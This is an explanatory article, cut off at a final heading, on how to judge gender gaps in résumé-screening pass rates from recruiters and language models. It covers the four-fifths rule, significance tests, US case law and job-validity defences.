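# How large a gender gap in hiring pass rates is acceptable, from human recruiters and from language models

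## What a gap in pass rates is, and how a language model produces one

Employers who receive many applications for a job usually screen them first, with a recruiter or software choosing who gets an interview and rejecting the rest. A group's pass rate, or selection rate, is the share of its applicants who pass this screen. Men and women seldom pass at exactly the same rate, so someone has to judge whether the difference is acceptable.

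Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the screen passes 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The pass rates are 30% and 24%, a gap of 6 percentage points. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.80, exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the gap is acceptable, because it could equally come from a screen that treats every woman's application as it would a man's with the same contents or from one that marks women down for being women.

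### Three gaps in one pile of applications

The 6-point difference in pass rates between all the men and all the women who applied is the raw gap. Suppose the job requires a licence, which 600 of the men and 480 of the women hold. The screen rejects everyone without it and passes half of the holders in each group, so 300 men and 240 women pass. The conditional gap is the difference in pass rates between men and women with the same job-related qualifications. Here it is zero, because licensed men and licensed women both pass at 50%, and the whole raw gap arises because more of the men hold the licence.

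If the screener also responds to names, licensed men might still pass at 50% while licensed women pass at 48%, purely because of their first names. About 230 women then pass, the raw gap widens to 7 points and the impact ratio falls to 0.77. An investigator can isolate the effect of names by submitting the same résumé twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The difference in pass rates over many such pairs is the paired gap. It is 2 points among licence holders but would be only about 1 point over the whole pool, because a résumé without the licence fails under either name. A paired gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what sort of résumés were tested.

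In that example the conditional and paired gaps coincide, but they can differ. A screener might ignore names and pass 30% of licensed applicants with a career break and 50% of those without one. If a tenth of the licensed women have a break and none of the licensed men do, the pass rate among licence holders is again 48% for women, against 50% for men. The paired gap is zero, because changing the name on a résumé doesn't affect the result. The conditional gap is 2 points if the comparison covers all licence holders, but zero if unbroken employment also counts as a qualification. Every conditional gap depends on what counts as a qualification, so whoever reports one has to justify that choice.

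Effects can also cancel. If 625 women held the licence and the penalty on women's names stayed in place, 300 women would pass alongside 300 men. The totals would look perfect, and each licensed woman would still have a slightly worse chance than a licensed man. In all four versions of the case, 600 men hold the licence and 300 of them pass:

| What lowers women's pass rate | Women with the licence | Women who pass | Raw gap | Impact ratio | Conditional gap (licence holders) | Paired gap (licence holders) |
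|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence only | 480 | 240 | 6 points | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence and names | 480 | about 230 | 7 points | 0.77 | 2 points | 2 points |
| Licence and career breaks | 480 | about 230 | 7 points | 0.77 | 2 points | 0 |
| Names only | 625 | 300 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 points | 2 points |

Real models produce mixtures of this kind. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used US population statistics to build about 61,000 artificial résumés in which education, experience, names and home states occur together roughly as they do among real workers. They had language models score the résumés, some with photographs attached, and split the effect of gender or race on the score into an effect through education and work experience, an effect through name and address, and a direct effect through none of these. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait,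 the direct and indirect effects worked in opposite directions and left a total near zero, so an auditor comparing only totals would have cleared all 6. Cases like the licence example, where qualifications alone explain the difference, were just as rare. In 53 of the 120 combinations, there were measurable effects through both qualifications and name and address.

US discrimination law has a separate term for each half of the example. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of sex or another protected trait, as the screener does when it marks down women's names. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, arises when a neutral practice, such as the licence requirement, screens out one group at a notably higher rate. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the US Equal Employment Opportunity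 Commission from 2021 to 2025, stresses that the law forbids disparate impact only when it is unjustified. An employer may keep a job-related requirement if no less discriminatory alternative exists. She contrasts this with a case the commission settled in 2021, in which a trucking company had turned away women, many of whom had already driven trucks successfully, over a test it could not show to be related to the job. A licence requirement could produce the same pass rates as that test and be far easier to defend.

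### From job posting to shortlist

AI is common in recruiting but not yet the norm. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% reported using AI in recruiting. The share using it for screening is at most 27%, because recruiting also includes tasks such as writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews. House (2026), in *The Real Impact of AI in HR*, lists résumé screening among the common uses. The 27% also includes users of AI other than language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

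A language-model screener is a hiring tool that uses a language model to score, rank or reject applications. The tool first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a very simple prompt. It tells the model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen. It then gives the firm, job title, location and date of a real posting, followed by the candidate's profile, with name, education and employment history. The model must answer with one word, yes or no. The prompt doesn't describe the job's duties, so the model must infer the work's demands from the title.

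In other designs, the model does more than answer yes or no. Yu and colleagues gave it a full job description and requested a suitability score from 0 to 100. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), the model compares two résumés for the same job and picks the stronger match or declares a tie. A tool could rank candidates by combining many such comparisons. The format can change the gap. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) paired equally qualified candidates and found that the differences in selection rates varied with the model, the job and whether the model could abstain or had to pick someone. An audit of a tool that uses scores may therefore reveal little about the gap when the same model has to choose between two people.

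Unless the answer is already yes or no, a cutoff then turns it into a shortlist. Cutoffs are older than language models. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) describes a traditional filter that counts the words a résumé shares with the posting's required keywords and advances anyone who reaches a set count. A newer kind converts the résumé and the posting into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measures how similar the two lists are, and advances candidates above a threshold. It can recognise a qualification that the applicant and employer word differently, which the keyword filter would miss.

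The size of the gap also depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose the model's scores average 70 out of 100 for men and 69 for women, both spread along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A cutoff that passes 30% of the men passes about 26.6% of the women, a gap of 3.4 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.89. If the employer raises the cutoff so that only 5% of the men pass, about 4% of the women do. The gap then looks better, at about 1 point, but the impact ratio looks worse, at 0.81, even though the model's scores haven't changed.

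To measure the paired gap, an investigator runs the screener on both versions of each application and counts the pairs that get different answers. Gao and colleagues did this with 48,048 pairs of men's and women's profiles per model. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the man got a yes in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The paired gap is the difference, 923 pairs, divided by the total, which is 1.92 points in favour of men. The two versions got the same answer in roughly 95% of pairs.

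### Where gender enters

The most obvious cue to an applicant's sex is the first name. Pronouns also reveal it in text written in the third person, such as a reference or a short biography. So does a women's engineering society or a women's rugby team listed under "activities", and a career gap of several years may suggest motherhood. Men and women may also describe similar work in different words. Real differences in qualifications, like the licence, would lead to different pass rates even if the screener couldn't tell who was a woman.

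A language model can give weight to these cues because they carry weight in the text it learned from. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes earlier work by Caliskan and colleagues, who found that numerical representations of words learned from ordinary text place men's names closer to career terms and women's names closer to family terms. Later training can weaken these associations or overcorrect for them, so the resulting gap need not disadvantage women.

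A language model can also learn a gender gap from past hiring decisions. If an employer trains a model to reproduce the scores its recruiters gave earlier applicants, and the recruiters marked women down, the model is likely to learn to do the same. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, studied this with 24,000 artificial profiles and two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They used one set of scores that ignored gender and another that they had deliberately biased against women. They tried two ways to stop the models from learning the bias. One repeatedly finds and deletes words that influence the score but have no bearing on the job. The other trains the model so that its internal representation of a résumé no longer reveals the applicant's gender. They report that this approach kept the trained models from reproducing the bias, though they had introduced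 that bias themselves, which made it easier to find than one nobody has measured.

Deleting names and pronouns does not fully hide gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed both from biographies in 2019 and found that other words stood in for gender, as Peña and colleagues note. Leaving out an explicit statement of sex or race achieves even less if the name stays. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect of gender or race in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé stated neither and had no photograph. Fixed rules generated those résumés from the same variables that the analysis holds constant, and the analysis sorts variables with many values into broad groups, so part of the effect it calls direct may well come from information in individual names that the groups failed to capture. The applicant is affected either way. Adding a photograph noticeably enlarged the direct effect in 8 of 20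 comparisons.

The wording of a job posting can also affect how models score men and women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small, freely downloadable models profiles that were identical except for a male or female label, and had them rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to the candidate. Postings with many words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the women's scores, and postings with words like "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. The job titles changed along with the vocabulary, from regional director to patient care coordinator, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording. A follow-up test identified the explicit gender label as the main cause, and few real résumés include one.

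### A recruiter with the same pile

A recruiter reading the same 2,000 applications sees the same names and career breaks, and can respond to them in the same ways. People also have personal preferences. The sociologist Lauren Rivera, whose work Kitahara and Yamaguchi draw on, found that interviewers at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure interests and manner of presenting themselves. She called this "cultural matching", which the firms described as fit with the organisation.

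The biggest difference between recruiters and language models is how easily an outsider can measure a gap. A recruiter would probably notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so researchers run correspondence studies, sending employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a trait such as the name. The largest of the studies that Gao and colleagues modeled theirs on, by Kline, Rose and Walters, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Such studies measure what employers do on average, and seldom what one recruiter does. A language model can process both versions of a résumé with no memory of the first. If it is set to always choose the most probable answer, as in Gao and colleagues' study, it should also give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Commercial hiring algorithms can be rerun in this way too. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues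 (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 4 million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms, and could work out what result each applicant would have got for every position in the data, including those the person never applied for.

In many firms the recruiter and the model screen the same résumés, so the recruiter's pass rates partly reflect the model's output. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated model that favoured some races over others. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time.

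## When a gap counts as large, and when it counts as more than chance

An employer must judge whether a measured gap is large and whether chance could have produced it. If a recruiter passes three of ten men and two of ten women, the gap is large but could easily be due to chance. A model that passes 50% of men and 48% of women has a small gap, but with 50,000 applicants of each sex, chance almost certainly doesn't explain it. US agencies and courts have used the four-fifths rule to judge size and tests of statistical significance to judge chance, and the results often conflict.

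### A compromise between 70% and 90%

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, but many employers used written tests that minority applicants failed at higher rates, whether or not employers intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held such practices illegal unless business necessity justified them. Officials then needed a way to decide which differences in pass rates to pursue.

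The four-fifths rule began in California. A panel of 32 professionals advising the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission framed it in 1971, according to the blog post *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (2009), and the commission published it in October 1972. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official explanation of the number, but they did find an account of the panel's discussions. According to that account, the panel wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff couldn't run one, and it chose 80% as a compromise between members who favoured 70% and members who favoured 90%. If that account is right, the threshold wasn't based on a study of hiring.

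In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and would generally not do so if it was above (EEOC, 1978). An employer below the threshold had to change the selection procedure or justify it, normally by showing its validity, meaning how well it measures or predicts job performance. An employer above the threshold usually had to do neither.

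In the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the agencies called the rule a practical way to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination. Their workload helps explain the choice. Watkins and Chen cite an estimate that the EEOC alone faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. Some employers' representatives had asked for a significance test instead, but the agencies replied that most employers fill too few posts in any one job for such a test to be the main tool.

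Some civil rights groups objected that the rule would permit some unlawful discrimination. The agencies replied in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, published in March 1979, that falling below the line creates only an initial inference, and that unlawful discrimination may be present whatever the difference in rates. For example, an employer who deliberately marks down women's names, and so passes 48% of qualified women and 50% of equally qualified men, has an impact ratio of 0.96 but is still treating women differently because of sex.

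### The written exceptions

Under the 1978 text, the agencies could depart from the rule in either direction. A ratio above 0.80 could still count as adverse impact if the difference was both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying. If a firm's reputation for turning women away deters all but the strongest female candidates, those who do apply may pass at nearly the men's rate, and the ratio will not show most of the harm, which happened before anyone applied.

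A ratio below 0.80 might not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. An employer who campaigns for female applicants may attract many who don't yet meet the requirements, which lowers women's pass rate without harming any woman's chances. The *Questions & Answers* gives the example of an employer who selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but the EEOC would not ask for evidence of validity based on these numbers alone. It could look at data from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere.

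The agencies also looked first at the whole selection process, from application to hire. They might therefore not examine a résumé screen with a ratio of 0.70 if later interviews favoured women enough to offset the gap. The women rejected by the screen could still bring their own cases.

### From rule of thumb to software metric

Courts never adopted the four-fifths rule as a legal test. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace how judges have used it in disparate impact cases. The person suing must first present a prima facie case, which means enough statistical evidence of a disparity that the employer has to justify the practice. A ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since judges have discounted low ratios from small samples and have let cases proceed with ratios above 0.80.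 The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for courts.

Software developers have often treated the four-fifths rule as much more than a rule of thumb. Watkins and Chen describe how algorithmic fairness researchers turned it into a formula called "disparate impact", which then spread through popular software toolkits. In the definition they examine, a set of decisions has disparate impact if the ratio of pass rates is 0.80 or lower. This formula drops the rule's exceptions and changes its boundary. The 1978 wording is "less than four-fifths", and the EEOC's worked example treats a ratio of exactly 0.80 as passing. An employer who passes 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women therefore satisfies the original rule but fails the software version.

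Raghavan and Kim add that developers commonly test a hiring model for differences in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to them, and rebuild the model until it passes. Passing may be little evidence that the model is any good, because a model that picks applicants at random would also pass if there were enough applicants.

Their main statistical complaint is that the rule flags the wrong cases. It doesn't account for sample size, so it produces false alarms in small pools. If a fair screen passes a quarter of applicants, and 100 men and 100 women apply, chance alone will push one sex's pass rate below four-fifths of the other's roughly a third of the time. With 1,000 of each, that happens less than 1% of the time. The rule also misses real differences, because a ratio of 0.96 passes even with strong evidence that the gap will continue.

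### Testing for chance

To test for chance, an investigator assumes that men and women are equally likely to pass and works out how surprising the observed gap would then be. For two pass rates the standard method is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the men's and women's pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of male and female applicants, and p is the pass rate for all applicants. The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance typically produces. The z value is the observed gap divided by the standard error.

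When 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women pass, the overall pass rate is 27% and the standard error of the gap is just under 2 percentage points. The 6-point gap is therefore about 3.0 standard errors (z = 3.0). If men and women had equal chances of passing, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one pool in 400. That probability, the p-value, is 0.25%. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the gap is due to chance, which also depends on how common biased screens are.

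By convention a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. Most US federal courts use this threshold in disparate impact cases. Applied to a few simple pools, it often disagrees with the four-fifths rule:

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | z | Ratio below 0.80? | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 3.0 | No | Yes |
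| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 100 of 200 | 96 of 200 | 0.96 | 0.4 | No | No |
| 25,000 of 50,000 | 24,000 of 50,000 | 0.96 | 6.3 | No | Yes |

The pools of 100 and 10 come from Raghavan and Kim. They point out that if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. The z-test is only a rough approximation for pools that small, so statisticians prefer Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly.

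The last two rows have the same pass rates and differ only in the number of applicants. When pass rates are near 50%, a gap has to reach almost 10 points to be significant with 200 men and 200 women, but only 0.6 points with 50,000 of each. Sample size is the first reason auditors call a model's gap significant when nobody has said the same of a recruiter's.

A statistically insignificant gap is also weak evidence that a recruiter is fair. Suppose a recruiter sees 200 men and 200 women and favours men by 2 percentage points. A z-test would detect this bias about 7% of the time, barely more often than the 5% of the time it would flag an unbiased recruiter. It would miss even a true gap of 10 points about half the time. Kim and Eisler (2026) add in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that even when a human gatekeeper's disparity is visible, its source is nearly impossible to isolate.

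Pooling can remove some of this difference. If 250 recruiters each saw 200 men and 200 women and each had a 2-point gap, hardly any would show a significant result alone, but their combined records would give the same z of 6.3 as the model's. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a race discrimination case before the First Circuit federal appeals court, black police officers challenged a hair test for cocaine that they said gave false positives for some types of hair. Pooling was decisive for some of the plaintiffs. In 2006, 5 of 522 black officers and cadets tested positive, against 2 of 1,289 white ones, a difference of 1.95 standard deviations, just short of the threshold. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests of black officers and cadets were positive, against 30 of 10,885 tests of white ones, a difference of 7.14 standard deviations.

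The police department objected that many of the same people had taken the test year after year, so the results weren't independent. The court set this aside because the department had not developed the argument. The objection is serious in principle and also applies to audits of language models. The formula treats every application as independent, but an auditor who makes 50,000 applications by changing the names on 50 résumés learns a lot about those résumés and much less about the rest of the labour market. The resulting z value can be far too high. Submitting each résumé under both a man's and a woman's name also requires a different test, because the two results are linked.

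If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its decisions don't vary from day to day as a recruiter's may. Chance can then affect the gap in its pass rates only through which people applied or which résumés the auditor chose.

### How the cutoff changes the ratio

Even with unlimited data, the impact ratio depends on the cutoff, as in the earlier example, where men's scores averaged 70 and women's 69. When the difference in scores is larger, the ratio can be above four-fifths at one ordinary cutoff and below it at another. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the women's average is 0.3 standard deviations below the men's. A cutoff that passes 10% of the men is 1.28 standard deviations above the men's average and 1.58 above the women's, so it passes only 5.7% of the women and the ratio is 0.57. If the employer lowers the cutoff until 90%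 of the men pass, 83.7% of the women pass and the ratio rises to 0.93.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap | Impact ratio | Men's rejection rate ÷ women's | z with 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 6.3 points | 0.93 | 0.61 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 11.8 points | 0.76 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 4.3 points | 0.57 | 0.95 | 3.6 |

Every row uses the same scores. An employer using them would satisfy the four-fifths rule if it passed at least about 60% of the men, and fail if it passed fewer. An employer who interviews one applicant in ten will therefore look much worse under this rule than one who interviews nine in ten, even if both use the same model.

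Raghavan and Kim doubt that the four-fifths rule ranks such cases correctly. They compare a process that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75 and the second passes at 0.81, although the first affects far fewer people. The ratio is still useful because it shows how much of her chance each woman loses on average. A woman whose chance of an interview falls from 10% to 5.7% has lost over two-fifths of it, but the 4.3-point gap makes that loss look minor. The gap in points shows how many women lose out per hundred who apply, and both figures need to be read alongside the pass rates.

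Selectivity also affects the z-test. Pass rates near 0% or 100% vary less by chance, so a gap of a given size takes fewer applicants to detect. By the formula above, detecting a gap between 0.1% and 5.1% takes roughly a tenth as many applicants as detecting one between 50% and 55%.

### Counting rejections instead of passes

The four-fifths rule compares pass rates. Comparing rejection rates instead can reverse the result, as it does in every row of the table above. When 90% of men and 83.7% of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.93, well above the 0.80 threshold. But 10% of men and 16.3% of women are rejected, so the men's rejection rate is 0.61 of the women's. With the strictest cutoff, the ratio of pass rates is below 0.80 but the ratio of rejection rates is above it, because almost everybody is rejected and the two rejection rates are nearly equal.

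In *Jones*, black police officers and cadets tested positive for drugs more than four times as often as their white colleagues. But about 99% of them passed the test in the average year, so hardly any calculation based on passing rates could show much of a gap. Califano and Kappelman (2012) report that the trial judge insisted on passing rates because the EEOC had written the rule about selection, not exclusion. They advised employers that analysing the same data another way may give a more favourable result.

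The EEOC had been less strict. In one of its 1979 examples, a policy of rejecting anyone with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants, so 90% and 96% pass, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

On appeal, the First Circuit showed that the four-fifths rule can mislead whether it is applied to retentions or dismissals. It imagined a police department that dismisses 90 of 500 black officers and none of 1,200 white officers. The department satisfies the rule because 82% of the black officers keep their jobs. If the court counted dismissals instead, the department would fail after dismissing a single black officer and no white officers. The z-test avoids this problem because swapping passes for failures reverses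 only the sign of the gap, so z is the same size either way.

### Whether a gap must also be large enough to matter

Practical significance is a judgment that a gap is large enough to matter, whatever the sample size. The Boston police department argued that people suing over disparate impact should have to show practical as well as statistical significance, because even very small differences become statistically significant in a large enough sample. The First Circuit illustrated this with a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. The difference from 50% is statistically significant, but it amounts to one flip in a thousand.

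The court accepted that there were good reasons to require practical as well as statistical significance. The EEOC's Guidelines mention both. Disparate impact law exists partly to expose hidden intent, and very small gaps are unlikely to come from it. And when a gap is tiny, nobody can be confident that a replacement procedure would reduce it.

The court still rejected a requirement of practical significance, mainly because nobody could define it. Statisticians have no accepted threshold for it like the 5% convention for statistical significance, so judges couldn't explain the standard to a jury and employers couldn't predict the outcome. The only candidate was the four-fifths rule, and the imaginary dismissals had shown its flaws. The court also didn't expect any single number to work, since the importance of a gap depends on what happens to the people affected. A small rise in a drug's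 mild side effects may be acceptable when the same rise in deaths would not be. In employment, the court thought that a gap on one part of a longer promotion test matters less than a gap on a drug test that gets officers fired. A résumé screen probably falls between them, because rejected applicants lose the chance at that job but can still apply to other employers.

Other courts have given size more weight. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found no disparate impact where the disparity was statistically significant but small. The First Circuit, which also cited the Tenth Circuit's *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), called the case law from other circuits sparse and divided. *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) criticises the First Circuit's decision and argues for practical significance.

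The difficulty of defining a large gap seems a weaker objection than the First Circuit suggested, because courts apply plenty of standards that nobody can reduce to a number, such as reasonable care. The First Circuit's better argument was that the law already deals with small gaps in other ways. An employer can defend the practice as job-related, and the person suing must then identify an alternative with a smaller disparity. If that person relied on a very large sample to prove the original gap, a court can fairly ask for equally strong evidence about the alternative, which is hard to produce when the gap is small. The First Circuit also asked why a practice that serves no sufficient business need should be kept merely because it harms few people.

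The court also relied on the fact that small gaps rarely reach statistical significance because the necessary data are often unavailable. This safeguard largely disappears with a language model, because an auditor can run the model on as many résumés as the budget allows.

### What a test is worth when samples are huge

Some critics conclude that significance tests are useless for very large systems. Two groups' true pass rates are almost never identical, so with enough applicants nearly every gap becomes significant, and significance is evidence of little except a large sample. Raghavan and Kim accept much of this. They write that with enough data, a test can detect small, idiosyncratic biases that may not warrant legal action, and they cite an article by Jacobs, Murphy and Silva subtitled "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad". If significance is the only trigger for scrutiny, a large employer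 with a 2-point gap can face more of it than a small employer with a 10-point gap.

A significance test doesn't measure how important a gap is. It rules out chance as a likely explanation, which is easy in a huge sample. The main issue is then the size of the gap, and a huge sample gives the most precise estimate of it. When 50% of 50,000 men and 48% of 50,000 women pass, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. It would therefore be unreasonable to dismiss the gap as noise or to suggest that it might really be 10 points.

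Large samples also show whether a gap is likely to last. The First Circuit made this point by comparing the dismissal of 100 of 900 black employees with the dismissal of one of nine. The proportions are the same, but the larger number gives much better grounds for expecting the disparity to continue. As long as employers use it on similar applicants, a model with a stable 2-point gap will pass about 1,000 fewer of every 50,000 women than it would at the men's rate.

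An investigator can also choose the smallest gap that would matter and test against that limit instead of zero. If the limit is 1 point, the model's 2-point gap exceeds it by 3.2 standard errors, so the excess is unlikely to be chance. If the limit is 3 points, the gap is below it by the same margin, and the employer has strong evidence of staying within the limit. A recruiter with the same pass rates who saw only 200 men and 200 women could not show that the gap was within 3 points, because the interval would run from about 8 points in favour of women to 12 in favour of men.

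## When a job requirement justifies a gap

An employer whose screen passes 30% of men and 24% of women can defend the gap by showing that it comes from something the job requires, such as a licence. The defence has four premises:

1. The job needs a certain ability or qualification, X.
2. The screen measures X.
3. The men and women who applied differ in X by enough to account for the gap.
4. No other screen would serve the employer as well and produce a smaller gap.

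The defence succeeds if all four of these are true and fails otherwise, however large or small the gap. Physical tests are the clearest cases, because men and women differ a lot on average in strength and endurance, and those differences are easy to measure.

### Height, strength and a twelve-minute run

Alabama once required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate in correctional psychology, weighed too little and sued. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on national figures showing that the two minimums together would exclude 41.13% of women and less than 1% of men, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.59.

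Alabama replied that guards need strength and that size is related to strength, but it offered no evidence of how closely, so the Court ruled against the minimums. The Court added that an employer who wants strong guards can test applicants' strength directly. Many women might fail such a test too, but a short woman who could restrain a prisoner would pass it.

Justice Rehnquist, who agreed with the result, thought Alabama might have won by arguing that guards need to look strong, because prisoners behave better around tall and heavy guards. He assumed this need without proving it, but if it exists, height and weight measure almost exactly what the job needs. This shows a weakness in the four-premise defence. An employer can make nearly any screen "measure X" by choosing X to match the screen, as a firm does when it says that the job needs someone who fits in. The employer therefore also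 has to prove that the job needs X.

The gap was far wider at the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which from 1991 required applicants for its transit police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of the men and 6.7% of the women passed, an impact ratio of 0.12. No one disputed that the gap was too large to be due to chance. *Third Circuit's Lanning v. SEPTA Decision* (Sharf, 1999) puts it at 5.56 standard deviations, using pass rates that also include 1991.

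The consultant who designed the test had spent about 20 hours riding trains with officers and had questioned 20 experienced officers. Those 20 thought it reasonable to expect an officer to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. He rejected that standard because he thought anyone could meet it. He knew officers would never have to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes on duty, but he considered that run an accurate measure of the aerobic capacity they needed.

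SEPTA's experts found that fitter officers made more arrests and won more commendations, which satisfied the trial judge. The Third Circuit sent the case back in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), holding that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. A correlation with arrests suggests that more fitness is better, but it would support an 11-minute or 13-minute limit just as well. SEPTA had also promoted and commended serving officers who failed its fitness test. Through a clerical error, it had hired a woman who failed the run, and it later nominated her repeatedly for awards such as Officer of the Year and made her one of its two defensive tactics instructors.

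SEPTA eventually won in *Lanning v. S.E. Pennsylvania Transp. Auth.* (2002), when the Third Circuit accepted that the run measured the minimum the job required. The pass rates were the same in both rulings, and only the legal standard and the court's view of the evidence had changed. The Public Interest Law Center, which represented the women, maintains in *Employment Discrimination at SEPTA* that no other municipal or transit police force in the country had so restrictive a test. That counts against the claim that the test was necessary, though patrolling subways on foot may be harder than most police work.

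Other employers have failed to justify physical tests. *Gender Normed Physical Ability Tests Under Title VII* (Levin, 2018) cites *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), in which the Eighth Circuit upheld a challenge to a test for factory workers.

A minimum is harder to apply when an employer can't take everyone who meets it. A firm with 2,000 applicants and 50 interview slots has to choose among qualified people, and it can reasonably prefer the better ones. To rank them by score, it needs evidence that higher scores above the minimum predict better work. Ranking police applicants by running time, for example, makes sense only if 11-minute runners tend to make better officers than 12-minute runners. Most résumé screens rank applicants, so they need this kind of evidence too.

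### How an employer shows validity

Psychologists who design hiring tests distinguish three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Content evidence shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Criterion evidence shows that people who score higher on the test do better on a separate measure of performance, called the criterion. Construct evidence shows that the test measures an underlying trait, such as endurance or conscientiousness, and that the job depends on that trait.

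The US Army's attempt to justify a fitness test involved all three. In 2019 it began trials of the Army Combat Fitness Test, which by 2021 had six events and the same minimum scores for every soldier. Hardison, Mayberry and colleagues reviewed the test for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In *Independent Review of the Army Combat Fitness Test* (2022), they found that 92% of enlisted men and 52% of enlisted women in the Regular Army passed, an impact ratio of 0.57. They thought that such a difference doesn't make a test flawed, but that it calls for close scrutiny of the evidence for the test.

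The Army had started with the content of the job, listing the tasks that soldiers perform in combat. It picked those that were physically demanding, common and critical for all soldiers, and built a timed simulation of them. It then looked for fitness events that predicted soldiers' times. Eight events explained 74% of the variation in times in one study and 84% in another, while the three events of the Army's previous test explained 42%. This is strong criterion evidence if the simulation resembles combat.

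Despite the overall figure, one event, the leg tuck, was weak. The Army included it to test core strength, and it requires a soldier to hang from a bar and pull the knees up. Scores on it tracked pull-ups much more closely than sit-ups, which suggests that it mostly measured arm and shoulder strength. The evidence that it measured core strength was therefore poor, and women did far fewer leg tucks than men. Leg tucks were also a weak predictor of time on the simulation, with a correlation of −0.23 for men and −0.11 for women, where −1 would mean that more leg tucks always went with a faster time and 0 would mean no relationship.

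An employer also needs to check whether a test predicts equally well for men and women. When Hardison and colleagues asked the Army to do this, its original formula predicted that women would do better on the simulation than they did, an error that favoured women. An error in the other direction would have understated what women could do, and a high overall correlation would have hidden it. The evidence is thin because the study that allowed the comparison included only 46 women.

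Showing that a test is valid for one job does not show that it is valid for another. RAND's *More Evidence Needed to Support Performance Goals of Current Army Combat Fitness* (2022) questioned whether every Army job requires combat tasks. Among the Army's cooks, 85% of the men and 42% of the women passed the fitness test. Even if the test perfectly predicted who could drag a casualty to safety, the Army would need a further argument to justify ending a cook's career for failing it.

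### When the yardstick is biased

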